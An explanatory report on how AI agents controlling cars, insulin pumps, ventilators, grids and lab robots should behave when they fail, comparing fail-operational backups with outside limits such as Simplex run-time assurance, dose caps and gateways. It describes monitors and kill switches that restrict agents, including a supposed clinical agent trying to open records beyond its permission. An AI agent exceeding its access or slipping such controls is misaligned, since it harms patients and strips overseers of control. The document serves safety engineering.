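# Fail-safe and lockout designs for AI agents that control vehicles, medical devices and other physical systems

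## What automatic systems do when something fails

Every automatic system that controls something physical needs a rule for what happens when part of it breaks. On a railway with semaphore signals, the arm returns to "danger" if its cable snaps, so a broken signal stops trains. Engineers call such a design fail-safe. A lockout goes further by keeping the system stopped until a person resets it. Other systems keep running with less performance or fewer functions, because stopping would hurt someone. Software now drives cars and adjusts doses from drug pumps with nobody at the controls, and it is not obvious which of these rules suits it.

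### One dead sensor, four designs

Suppose the temperature sensor burns out on a large engine that drives a generator. A controller uses the sensor's readings to adjust the flow of cooling water with a valve.

An automatic system may respond to a failure by stopping. For example, a monitor shuts an engine down when it loses a sensor reading, and the engine may start again when the reading returns. If the cause is a loose wire, the engine may stop and restart many times in an afternoon.

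A design that stops and locks also shuts the engine off when the reading is lost, but keeps it off after the reading returns. Someone has to walk over to the engine and press a reset button, preferably after checking the wire.

The engine can also keep running at reduced efficiency. *Valve Failure Modes*, a page of an online textbook on industrial instruments and the source of the engine example, uses this solution. A spring holds the cooling valve open and air pressure pushes it shut, so a loss of air opens it. The designer then arranges every instrument upstream so that a weak signal also opens the valve. The temperature transmitter sends a current between 4 and 20 milliamps, and the designer sets it to send less current when the engine is hotter. A switch on the transmitter makes a burnt-out sensor produce 4 milliamps, the same signal as a very hot engine. The valve then opens fully, and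 the engine runs cooler than it should and wastes some fuel.

If the same switch is set the other way, the system carries on as if nothing had happened. The burnt-out sensor produces 20 milliamps, which in this loop stands for a cold engine. The controller shuts the valve, as it should for that reading, and the engine overheats while the signal stays within its normal range.

The best design depends on what the generator powers. If it powers a workshop, a shutdown means some lost work. If it is a hospital's standby supply, a shutdown may be the worst outcome, and running too cool is trivial by comparison.

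A *fault* is a defect or wrong internal state, such as the burnt-out sensor in the example. A *failure* is the resulting loss of a function the system should perform, here temperature control. A failure can occur long after the fault that causes it. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, call a fault dormant until something activates it. They also define a stage between fault and failure, the *error*, which is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure.

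A *safe state* is a condition in which the system can be left alone for a stated length of time without doing unacceptable harm. A *fail-safe* system enters a safe state when it fails. A *fail-operational* system keeps performing its essential functions after a failure, possibly in reduced form. Both terms can apply to the same event. If a failure makes a cooling valve spring open while the engine keeps generating power, the valve is fail-safe and the engine is fail-operational. Stopping does not by itself make a system fail-safe. Avižienis and colleagues use "fail-stop" for a system that fails only by halting, and "fail-safe" for one whose failures are all minor, meaning that the harm they do is similar in size to the benefit of the service.

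Car engineers often give the reduced form its own name, "fail-degraded". In *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021) found that writers on automated driving use all these terms widely but mostly without defining them, and that car safety standards largely do the same. A claim that a vehicle is fail-operational therefore means little until its maker lists which functions continue after a failure and how well they work.

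### Fail-closed is a different property from fail-safe

A *fail-closed* system withholds the action when it fails or cannot confirm that acting is permitted. A *fail-open* system lets the action go ahead. Both terms describe what the system does, whereas "fail-safe" describes the effect on people, so a system of either kind can easily turn out not to be fail-safe.

Electric door locks are a clear example. In the building trade, a "fail safe" lock opens when the power goes out, and a "fail secure" (fail-closed) lock stays locked. NIH's *Fail Safe vs. Fail Secure Electronic Locksets* (2020) advises fail-secure locks for most doors at the US National Institutes of Health, except where people need to get in quickly in an emergency. On most of these doors, the lock only controls entry, so anyone inside can still leave during a fire, as iDigHardware's *FAQs about Fail Safe and Fail Secure* (2022)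 explains. But NIH also has high-security doors that stay electrically locked from the inside until someone scans a credential. If a door like that has no other release, the same fail-secure behavior traps people in a fire.

The US standards institute NIST distinguishes *fail safe* from *fail secure* in its glossary. When a fail-safe system fails, it protects life and property but may let an intruder in, while a fail-secure system keeps the intruder out but may still do damage.

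A valve's dangerous position depends on what flows through the pipe. A fuel valve should normally fail closed, but an engine's cooling valve must not, because cutting off the coolant would destroy the engine. The rule in *Valve Failure Modes* is to decide the safest position first, then choose instruments that drive the valve there, even if the resulting wiring looks odd.

Even a well-chosen fail-safe position covers only the failures that the designer had in mind. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' safety bulletin *Can a Fail-Open Valve Fail Closed?* (2020) describes a batch reactor with a fail-open valve on its chilled water. The valve was designed to open only on a loss of air or power, but the mechanical link broke between its actuator and its positioner, the part that receives the control signal. The valve stayed shut while the control screen showed it fully open. The temperature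 rose, alarms sounded, and for seven minutes the operator could not find the problem and did not open the emergency bypass. The emergency shutdown system then dumped the reactor's contents into a containment pit. Nobody was hurt, but some material escaped into the environment.

### Trips and lockouts

The shutdown that emptied the reactor was a *trip*, an automatic stop set off by a monitor. In *Control systems*, Britain's Health and Safety Executive groups trips with alarms, emergency shutdown and interlocks (devices that block an action until certain conditions hold), and distinguishes them from process control, which runs a plant within its normal limits. A *lockout* is a trip that stays in effect, even after its cause has gone, until a person deliberately resets the system.

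Gas burners show how finely engineers can grade the choice. If the flame goes out and the gas keeps flowing, the next spark may cause an explosion. CEN's *Automatic gas burner control systems for gas burners and gas burning appliances* (2003), a European standard since replaced by newer editions, gives makers a code letter for each permitted first response to a lost flame:

- Spark restoration (R) switches the igniter back on without fully interrupting the gas.
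- Recycling (C) shuts the burner down and then automatically repeats the whole start-up sequence.
- Volatile lockout (V) shuts it down until someone presses reset, or until the mains power goes off and comes back.
- Non-volatile lockout (L) shuts it down until someone presses reset, and nothing else will clear it.

Another letter gives the final action, and recycling is not one of the options. A burner may try a full restart after losing its flame, but it may not keep restarting indefinitely.

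The difference between the two lockouts determines whether a person has to act before the system restarts. A power cut at night can clear a volatile lockout while everyone in the house is asleep, but a non-volatile lockout remains in place. According to the manual for one commercial burner control, the LME7, hosted by ManualsLib, the locked state persists through a mains failure and a red lamp stays lit. The manual also allows an immediate reset, so the lock guarantees that a person acts before the burner runs again, but not that they have found out why the flame went out.

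"Lockout" has at least three other meanings in the fields that matter here, and none of them involves a machine that has failed.

On a patient-controlled painkiller pump, the lockout interval is the period after each dose when the pump does not respond to further button presses. The interval is part of the pump's normal operation, guards against overdose, and ends automatically when a timer runs out.

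Maintenance workers in factories and hospital plant rooms use a procedure called lockout/tagout. Before reaching into a machine, a worker isolates its power, padlocks the isolator and hangs a name tag on it, so nobody can start the machine by mistake. The lock protects the worker who fitted it, and the machine may have no fault at all.

In cars with driver assistance, a driver who keeps ignoring warnings to watch the road may lose the use of the feature for the rest of the drive or longer. The driver's behaviour triggers this lockout, so the driver has to take over even though the car's steering and sensing may have no fault. This is nearly the reverse of a burner lockout, in which the machine stays off until a person lets it start again.

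### Time to harm

Whether any of these designs protects people depends largely on the *time to harm*, which is the time between a fault or a stop and the first serious injury if nobody intervenes.

Two industries use quantities similar to this one. In process plants it is the process safety time, which EEMUA's *Process Safety Time*, following the international standard IEC 61508-2, defines as the period between a failure and the hazardous event if the safety function does not act. In cars it is the fault tolerant time interval, the minimum time from a fault in the electronics to a possible hazardous event. Texas Instruments, whose chips go into both kinds of equipment, treats the two as similar. ManualsLib's *Configuring the safety program*, the manual for one industrial safety controller, requires designers always to assume the longest possible response of a safety function, which must be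 shorter than the process safety time. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, cites a common rule of thumb that the response should take less than half of the time available, and describes the figure as a judgement about how much margin is prudent.

The fault tolerant time interval is less exact than it looks. Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues (2024), in *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*, point out that car makers can record exactly when a fault occurs but rely on subjective judgement for when the hazardous event begins. They propose scoring the danger around the car from 0 to 100, using distance, relative speed, acceleration and road conditions. Engineers then inject a fault and measure how long the score takes to cross a threshold, which somebody still has to choose. The shortest such time for each hazard becomes its interval.

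Both industrial definitions start the clock at the fault. For a machine that people depend on, a second clock starts when it stops. The basic test is that detection, stopping and human recovery must together take less time than harm does, and a design has to pass it on both clocks:

- **After the fault:** the time to detect it, plus the time to stop, plus the time for anything a person must still do to end the danger, must be less than the time to harm from the fault.
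- **After the stop:** the time for someone to notice, reach the system and restore the function (or replace it by other means) must be less than the time to harm from the stopped state.

A gas boiler passes both tests in most weather. The control shuts the gas valve quickly, and a house without heating becomes dangerous only slowly, although in a hard frost a frail occupant may be in danger within a single night. The batch reactor is a less reassuring case. Its operator had not restored the cooling after seven minutes, and people were safe because the emergency shutdown did not depend on the operator.

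A car at 110 kilometres an hour covers about 30 metres every second, which leaves almost no time for a person to intervene. When an automated driving system fails, the car is usually designed to reach a stable stopped position, which the industry calls a minimal risk condition. How long that position stays safe depends on where the car has stopped. A patient whose treatment stops may have hours or only minutes before being harmed, depending on the treatment.

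### Which AI systems control physical processes

The valves, door locks and burners above can all work without learned software. The AI systems that control physical or clinical processes in 2026 fall into roughly three groups, and what is true of one group may not be true of another.

Learned systems have advanced furthest in driving. Waymo's taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities without a driver, and many more private cars have assistance features that steer and brake while a human stays responsible. These systems learned much of what they do, especially how to recognize other road users, from recorded examples.

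Closed-loop medical controllers measure something in the patient and adjust the treatment accordingly. Automated insulin systems read glucose every few minutes and change the flow of a pump, and some ventilators alter their own settings. Some of these controllers adapt to the patient, but many run formulas that engineers wrote and tuned, so it would be a mistake to treat their record as evidence about learned software without checking what each one runs.

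The newest group is language-model agents, in which a language model chooses commands and sends them to other programs or to equipment. Researchers have connected these agents to laboratory instruments and robots. In hospitals, they still mostly handle records and messages rather than controlling devices such as pumps.

Unlike a conventional controller, a learned one has no complete specification. The burner standard could list the ways each electronic component may break, and require makers to show what the control does after a first internal fault and then after a second, because someone had written down the whole sequence the control should follow. Nobody has written down everything a driving system should do on every street. According to Avižienis and colleagues, a system can fail either by departing from its specification or because the specification did not adequately describe what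 the system was for. Learned software can easily fail in the second way, and testing it against the specification will not reveal the failure.

An AI agent's errors also look like normal output. A broken wire gives zero milliamps, a value that no working transmitter sends, so a simple circuit can detect the fault and act on it. A vision system that overlooks a pedestrian still produces a list of the objects around the car in the usual format, with one missing. A language model that picks the wrong dose writes it as fluently as the right one. Conventional equipment can also fail this way, as the reactor's control screen did. Burner engineers call it flame simulation when a detector signals a flame that isn't there, and some burner controls regularly check their own detectors for this fault. That check is simple because a flame is either present or absent, but no comparable check exists for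 whether a car has correctly interpreted a junction. When such a fault goes undetected, the first term in the time-to-harm test has no upper limit, and a faster stop or a quicker human response does not reduce the total.

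## The case for keeping essential functions running

Engineers who favour fail-operational designs start from processes that continue whether or not anything controls them, such as the flight of an airliner at cruising height or the motion of a car in the fast lane of a motorway. A gas burner can lock out because a house can go without heating for a while, but the airliner needs its flight computers and the car needs its steering without interruption. Withdrawing control in these cases is itself a failure, and sometimes a worse one than the fault that prompted it. On this view, the designer has to identify the minimum that the system must keep doing and ensure that a fault cannot stop it.

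How long the minimum essential functions must keep running varies widely. An airliner needs them until it lands, possibly hours later, and a patient on a ventilator needs them until staff can take over. A car may need them for less than a minute. BSI (2023), the British standards body, defines *fallback* in automated driving as the process that delivers the full driving task once the automation has ceased to operate. If the trip cannot continue, that process has to end in a stop. Even a car that is about to stop therefore has to keep some functions running, because it needs working steering and brakes to do so.

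### Spare channels and votes

The obvious way to keep a function running is to duplicate it. A *channel* is a complete path from a sensor, through a computer, to the motor or valve it drives. Suppose a car has two steering channels, either of which can steer alone, and each fails during a given journey with probability 0.001. If the failures are independent, the car loses its steering with probability 0.001 × 0.001, or once in a million journeys.

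A second steering channel can easily take over if the first one fails by falling silent. If the failed channel keeps sending a wrong steering angle, a device that compares the two can detect that they disagree but not which of them is right. Unless the faulty channel can detect its own fault, the cautious response is to stop using both, which causes the loss of steering that the second channel was meant to prevent. With three channels, two can outvote the third and the steering continues to work. Engineers call these arrangements "one out of two" and "two out of three", after the number of channels that have to work.

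The voting rule in a monitor that trips a system affects both how often it misses a danger and how often it stops the system unnecessarily. In a one-out-of-two monitor, either channel can trip the system alone, so the monitor misses a danger only if both channels fail, but a false alarm from either one stops the system. If each channel has a 0.001 probability of raising a false alarm, the probability of a false stop is about 0.002. In a two-out-of-three monitor, no single channel can cause a stop or prevent one. If each channel also has a 0.001 probability of missing a danger, and errors are independent, the monitor misses a danger about three times in a million, since any of three pairs might fail together. False stops are just as rare.

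All these figures assume that the channels fail independently, which is seldom true of real equipment. Two channels may share a power supply, a compartment that floods, a software bug or a technician who made the same mistake on both. Reliability engineers often allow for this with a *beta factor*, the share of each channel's failures that comes from a cause affecting all the channels at once. If that share is 10%, each channel's 0.001 probability of failure splits into 0.0001 from shared causes and 0.0009 from independent ones. The pair fails with probability 0.0001 + 0.0009², or about once in ten thousand journeys. Adding the second channel therefore makes a steering failure about ten times less likely, whereas it would be a thousand times less likely if the channels were fully independent.

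Further channels barely change the result:

| Arrangement | Function lost, if failures are independent | Function lost, if 10% have a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two channels, one must work | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 9,900 |
| Three channels, two must work | about 1 in 330,000 | about 1 in 9,800 |
| Three channels, one must work | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | about 1 in 10,000 |

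With ten spare channels, the chance of failure would still not fall below one in ten thousand, but cutting the common-cause share from 10% to 1% would make the two-channel design about nine times less likely to fail. The 10% is only an illustration, and for a new kind of equipment nobody knows the true share until many units have failed.

### When the channels are learned models

Learned software makes it hard to keep down the share of failures that have a common cause. Two computers running copies of one model protect against a burnt-out chip, but if both copies receive the same camera image, they will normally miss the same pedestrian. Separately trained models should do better, though perhaps not by much. Developers tend to train on similar data, so both training sets lack the same rare scenes and contain the same labelling mistakes. Some scenes are also hard, and any model is more likely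 to get them wrong.

Software engineers met this problem long before learned models. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson had programmers at two universities independently write 27 versions of a program from the same specification, then ran them on a million test cases. The versions were individually very reliable, but more than one failed on the same test far more often than would be expected if their failures were independent.

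*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the errors of more than 350 language models. On one public leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across different developers and architectures. A device that raised an alarm when two such models disagreed would have missed about six in ten of the cases in which both were wrong. In a vote of three, two models with the same mistake would have outvoted the one that was right.

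The 60% figure is a good reason not to treat channels as independent just because different companies made them. However, it comes from models answering test questions and screening job applications, so it is not an estimate for driving systems or medical controllers.

Using different types of physical sensors is likely to work better, because low sun that blinds a camera doesn't affect radar. But if one trained network combines both signals into a single picture of the road, that network is again a single channel.

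### A simpler backup and a smaller job

A designer can add a simple backup channel instead of a second sophisticated one. A car's backup controller, for example, might only keep the car in its lane and brake, using its own sensors, computer and power supply. It cannot finish the journey, but engineers can specify everything it should do and test it against that specification.

Standards differ on who or what should bring a failed vehicle to a stop, according to *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026). SAE J3016, which defines the levels of driving automation, allows either the user or the automated driving system to do it. ISO/TR 4804 assigns this to the automated system, while a design by Ackermann uses a separate system. A separate system seems best for learned driving software, because the software then doesn't have to manage its own failure.

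When a fault disables only part of a system, the system can also keep running with fewer functions. Airbus's fly-by-wire airliners, whose flight controls use no machine learning, do this in steps. In "normal law", the computers block commands that would stall the aircraft. After certain failures they drop to "alternate law", which has fewer of these protections, and then to "direct law", in which the control surfaces follow the pilot's stick directly. The pilots get less help at each step but can still fly the aircraft.

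A road vehicle can keep running with reduced speed, range or authority. Reducing speed probably helps the most, because halving it cuts the braking distance to about a quarter, and a shorter view ahead may then be enough. Reducing range could mean keeping off motorways or driving only as far as the depot. With reduced authority, the system could still steer but no longer overtake.

The *AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023), from the vehicle-engineering firm HORIBA MIRA, borrows the "minimum equipment list" from aviation to make reduced operation checkable. For each driving mode, the manufacturer lists the subsystems that must be free of faults and defines the conditions in which the mode is valid. A vehicle that loses a long-range radar can then switch to a slower mode that does not require it. *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* similarly calls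 for a hierarchy of stopped conditions to match different degrees of damage.

### The UN rules of 2026

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle regulation adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, as The Straits Times reported in *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The rules consist of two instruments, each under a separate treaty. Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement in which countries recognize each other's vehicle approvals. The parallel Global Technical Regulation falls under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States. It applies to manufacturers only through each country's own rulemaking, as the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, explains in *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

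Regulation 185 is not yet binding. UN News, in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, expected it to enter into force in roughly a month, but a formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, still describes it as a draft. It will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object.

When an automated system can no longer drive safely, the rules require it to fall back to a *mitigated risk condition*. The *ADS guidance and interpretation document* on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rulemaking, summarizes the drafters' guidance on this condition. The vehicle should be fully stopped with its parking brake on, and may have its hazard lights flashing. The requirements specify when a vehicle must reach this condition, but not how or where. The guidance also leaves the location much more open, and its examples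 include stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway and driving to the nearest parking spot.

What happens next depends on whether anyone is ready to take over. The rules separate two types of automated feature. In the first, ADSF-1, the system can transfer control to a *fallback user*, according to drafting papers summarized by GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Without a fallback user, the system must reach the stopped condition itself. SAE already expected this of systems at its two highest levels of automation, as noted in a commentary from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022).

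GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to remove explanation for para. 7.3.1.14 (UNR text)* (2026) records that the drafters had not fully explored how fallback would differ between the two types. Their experts recommended removing the explanation rather than speculating.

The rules also don't set a numerical reliability target for the fallback. The law firm Sidley, in *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026), describes the performance requirements in the draft Global Technical Regulation as qualitative, with phrases such as "shall not cause a collision". According to session notes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the UN forum in March that the rules rely less on pass/fail tests than on the maker's safety management, its monitoring of vehicles in service, and its *safety case*.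 A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough.

A European Commission proposal among the drafting papers encourages makers to justify which scenarios they chose for testing the fallback, and how many. It also drops earlier references to statistical methods for setting the sample size. Two makers could therefore test their fallbacks quite differently and both comply.

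Makers will have to report cases in which a vehicle needed to reach a mitigated risk condition and failed to. The engineering body SAE points out in *Annex 3-Failure to achieve an MRC* (2026) that this duty does not cover a vehicle that reaches the condition in an unsafe place, a term the regulation leaves undefined. For example, a car that stopped just past a blind bend would not count as a failure under this heading. The duty also does not cover conflicts with other traffic during the manoeuvre.

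### From "minimal" to "mitigated"

Earlier standards mostly used the term *minimal risk condition*. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023) defines the purpose of the stop as reducing the risk of a collision or other loss. Under that definition, the risk doesn't have to be minimal, only lower than it would otherwise have been.

The term "minimal risk condition" caused confusion for years. Stolte and colleagues distinguish this condition from a safe state in their taxonomy and hold that it "may exceed the accepted risk threshold", as *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* notes. ISO/TR 4804 describes a vehicle moving between minimal risk conditions, which is odd if each is already a minimum. The Stanford commentary calls the term ambiguous, and its author had proposed a hierarchy of conditions years earlier.

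Unlike "minimal", "mitigated" implies only that the vehicle is in less danger than if it had carried on, which can be true of a stop in a live lane. The new term is more accurate, but it does not make any particular stop safer. The drafters introduced it gradually, and as late as May 2026 they were still replacing "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in tables in both instruments.

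### Graceful degradation in software agents

Some designers of language-model agents have adopted the same idea, which they call *graceful degradation*. *AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) proposes a governance framework in which an agent that fails moves into a restricted mode instead of ending its work.

One example is a clinical support agent that tries to open the records of patients who are not assigned to its clinician. A monitor detects the attempt and restricts the agent. The agent can still summarize charts it is permitted to see and refer to medical guidelines, but it cannot issue new queries or change any data. The system also quarantines the route the agent used so staff can investigate.

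The framework also includes increasingly strong responses, and it tries to reserve stopping the agent for serious cases. The system can slow down the agent's use of a tool, pause the agent, cut it off from sensitive resources or, in critical cases, use a kill switch from which the agent cannot recover. The kill switch is stricter than a lockout, which a person can reset.

Khan and colleagues proposed all this but did not report testing it. Their validation plan calls for 50 to 100 scenarios, with measures such as how often an intervention halts harmful behaviour in time. Their figure of a halt within 200 milliseconds with at least 99.9% reliability is an example of a target that a hospital might set, not a test result.

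Read-only mode may not carry over well from records to physical equipment. It suits an agent that handles records because leaving a chart unedited for an hour usually does no harm. But an agent that sets a pump or moves a robot arm stops controlling it in read-only mode, so something else has to run the pump or hold the arm in the meantime. Degrading the agent therefore helps only if a working lower-level controller can take over.

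### Whether a degraded AI is safe enough

One objection is that a restricted AI may make the same errors as an unrestricted one. A vision model that cannot recognize a motorcyclist lying in the road will still miss the motorcyclist at 30 kilometres an hour. The lower speed makes a collision less severe and gives other sensors more time to react, but it does not correct the model's error. A clinical agent in read-only mode may still summarize a chart incorrectly, and a doctor may act on the summary. People may even trust a restricted AI more than they did before, because they assume that any function the monitor left running is sound.

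Defenders of fail-operational design can reply that the backup does not need to use machine learning. The controller that keeps a vehicle in its lane and brakes has a specification that engineers can test it against. A backup can also be as simple as the preset rate that some insulin pumps return to when their automation stops.

Switching to a simple backup controller is a good option when that controller can do the essential job for long enough. On a motorway, holding a lane and braking is often enough. A simple controller can't get a car clear of a busy junction, so if the main system fails halfway across, the backup may only be able to stop the car there. The backup also has to deal with whatever situation the main system has created, such as a car already going too fast for a bend. Because the backup is almost always idle, a fault in it can go unnoticed for years unless someone tests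 it regularly.

A system with a backup controller also needs a way to decide when to switch to it. If a wire breaks, a simple circuit can make the switch. But if the main model is confidently wrong, a working backup may never receive control. Leaving the decision to the model would defeat the purpose of the backup, so the design needs a monitor outside the model. A monitor that can recognize a dangerous command in time to switch controllers could also just block the command.

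## The case for limits outside the AI

Engineers who favour blocking dangerous commands treat an AI agent as a fallible operator. The agent may run the equipment, but they believe nobody's safety should depend on its being right. In their designs, simple equipment that works independently of the agent checks each command before it reaches the motor, valve or pump and blocks the dangerous ones.

A speed limiter holds a lorry to 90 km/h whether the driver is in a hurry, drunk or asleep. A limit outside an AI likewise works without anyone having to diagnose what is wrong with the AI. This is a large advantage with learned software, which has no complete specification and whose errors look like normal output.

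*Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language-model agents that operate X-ray instruments at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. A prompt can include an instruction not to drive a motor past a certain point, but the researchers do not count this as a safety boundary because the model may misinterpret or misapply it.

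### How the Simplex architecture works

*Run-time assurance* means checking a controller's commands while the system is running and replacing the unsafe ones. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe several forms of it, including the *Simplex architecture*, which dates from the 1990s. A typical version repeats four steps, often several times a second:

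1. An *untrusted controller* proposes a command. It can be a neural network, other complex software or a human pilot.
2. A *monitor* predicts what state the system would be in after following that command until the next check.
3. A *switching rule* compares the predicted state with the set of states from which the backup can still keep the system safe. If the state is in the set, the command goes through unchanged.
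4. If it is not, a *trusted backup* takes control. The backup is usually a simple controller that engineers have verified in advance, such as one that only brakes.

The guarantee comes from checking every command. If the system starts in a state that the backup can handle, each command that passes the check leaves it in another such state, and the backup keeps it in one whenever a command fails. The untrusted controller therefore can't take the system out of these states, whatever commands it sends. This is true however the untrusted controller works, so a developer can replace the model without verifying the safety layer again. Hobbs and colleagues add that run-time assurance is no substitute for having some confidence in the main controller.

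Aircraft makers have used the idea for decades. According to *Certified Control* (2021), the Boeing 777 runs a complex main controller alongside a second one, based on the control laws of the older 747, that keeps the aircraft within the limits of the earlier design. *S3A* (2012) lists pacemakers and a fleet of remote-controlled cars as other uses of Simplex.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a rescue in which the untrusted controller was a person. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. An automatic ground-collision system, Auto GCAS, then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system only had to predict that the aircraft was about to hit the ground,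 so it did not need to detect that the pilot was unconscious. No learned software was involved, but the same reasoning would apply if a neural network had been flying.

The designer also has to decide when the untrusted controller gets control back. An *unlatched* design returns control as soon as the danger has passed, which can make the system switch repeatedly between controllers and wear out its actuators. A *latched* design waits for a separate condition. Auto GCAS holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a collision-free course. Other designs keep the AI locked out and the backup running until a person assesses the problem and hands control back.

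### The recoverable region

The set of states in step 3 is the *recoverable region*. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines it as the states from which the backup can keep the system within its safety limits from then on, without leaving the region. It excludes some states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which has not hit anything but which no braking system could stop in time.

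Suppose an AI is driving at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. The backup controller can only brake. The brakes take 0.5 seconds to act, during which the car holds its speed, and then slow it by 6 m/s². The distance it needs to stop is:

15 × 0.5 + 15² ÷ (2 × 6) = 7.5 + 18.75 = 26.25 metres

If the monitor intervenes when the gap is 26.25 metres, the car stops just as it reaches the obstacle. If it intervenes at 20 metres, the car hits the obstacle at about 8.7 m/s (31 km/h), even though the backup has worked perfectly.

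The switch therefore has to come before the edge of the region. A monitor that checks ten times a second may measure a gap just above 26.25 metres, let the AI continue, and find the gap 1.5 metres shorter at the next check. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a common remedy, which is to shrink the region by a margin based on how fast the state can change and the time between checks. In this example, the threshold becomes at least 27.75 metres. It has to be larger still if the AI can accelerate between checks or if the distance sensor can overestimate the gap.

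The region also depends on speed and on the grip that the designer assumes:

| Speed | Gap needed, braking at 6 m/s² | Gap needed on a slippery road, braking at 3 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 13.3 m | 21.7 m |
| 15 m/s (54 km/h) | 26.25 m | 45 m |
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 90 m | 165 m |

A monitor with one fixed distance would be wrong at most speeds, so it has to check speed and gap together. It also needs a realistic figure for grip, because if the designer assumes a dry road and the road is icy, the car can crash even when the monitor calculates correctly.

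### A cap on drug dose

In medicine, the equivalent is a cap on how much of a drug a pump can deliver in an hour. Suppose an AI controls a pump, and a doctor sets a limit of 6 milligrams of a sedative in any 60 minutes. The pump keeps its own record of what it has delivered. If the patient has had 5 milligrams in the past hour and the AI orders 2 more, the pump gives at most 1 and alerts a nurse.

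The pump has to keep a running total of the drug delivered over the last 60 minutes. If the count restarted on the hour, the AI could deliver 6 milligrams at 9:59 and another 6 at 10:01 without breaking the hourly limit. The limit also has to be below the dose that causes harm, because a drug already in the body keeps acting after the pump stops.

A dose cap is cruder than the braking rule. It doesn't account for the patient's condition, so a dose below the cap may still be too much for someone frail. It also has no backup controller, so when the pump blocks a dose, the patient gets less of the drug. That may be acceptable for a sedative, but it could be dangerous with a drug that keeps up the patient's blood pressure. Such a drug needs a minimum rate as well as a maximum, and something other than the AI has to maintain the minimum.

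### Guidance for language-model agents

Language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, according to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Operational technology means computers that monitor or control physical equipment, such as dams and wastewater plants. Nine government agencies from seven countries issued the guidance jointly, led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its Australian counterpart.

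Voluntary guidance advises plant operators to set safe operating bounds for devices, to limit active control by AI unless a human is in the loop, and to choose thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. It also warns that human supervision may be too slow when an AI directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Automatic limits are more useful than supervision in those cases.

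For power grids, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A-CPES*, propose rules based on time scale. They keep agents away from the protection equipment and frequency control that act within milliseconds to seconds, because that equipment must behave predictably and pass standard tests. They expect agents to be most valuable over minutes to days, where human dispatchers already make the decisions. Their framework has five modes:

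| What the agent does | Time scale | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Observes only | Any | Take all the actions |
| Advises, for example on tomorrow's schedule | Hours to days | Approve every result |
| Plans in stages, for example rescheduling during the day | Minutes to hours | Check selected stages |
| Acts within set limits, for example on voltage or storage | Seconds to minutes | Step in if it goes outside them |
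| Makes commitments to other companies | Settlement cycle | Audit afterwards |

The boundary is blurry because an agent acting within set limits may operate on a timescale of seconds, close to the range the framework reserves for conventional equipment. The framework is also a proposal that has not been used in operation. Zhang and colleagues note that the few existing prototypes control simulated grids.

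Du and colleagues, whose agents operate real instruments, recommend that firmware or the instrument's control layer enforce limits on travel ranges, speeds, exposure times and forbidden combinations of settings wherever possible, and that ordinary, predictable program code enforce them otherwise. A request outside the permitted range should fail closed before it reaches the hardware, and an operator must be able to override the agent immediately.

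They also recommend a gateway between the agent's computer and the control system. The gateway lets the agent read a named list of values and change only those that its task requires. Because the gateway sits outside the agent's software, no change to the agent's code can remove the restriction. A shared lock prevents two programs from moving the same instrument at once and expires safely if the program holding it fails. People confirm actions that the agent could not undo.

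This advice draws on practical experience at a research facility, where a refused command often wastes little more than instrument time. Failing closed is an easy choice there, but it would be harder for an agent that adjusted a ventilator.

### Dangers that no limit describes

A limit outside the AI stops only actions that break a rule someone has defined in terms equipment can measure. A dose cap won't stop an agent from ordering the wrong drug at a permitted dose. Similarly, a car can keep a safe distance from everything around it and still drive into a street the police have closed.

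Supporters of outside limits can reply that rules need not be simple numbers. *LabGuard* (2026) describes a way to turn written laboratory rules into monitors for robots. In one example, a robot's controller proposes a transfer that would release chlorine gas by mixing hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient of bleach. The monitor blocks the transfer before it starts.

Another system, SafeGate, checks whole tasks before a robot begins them. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) reports that, in experiments, SafeGate accepted significantly fewer harmful tasks than the methods it was compared with, while still accepting a high proportion of safe ones. When a hazardous task did not match anything in its library, SafeGate prompted the user to add a new hazard template.

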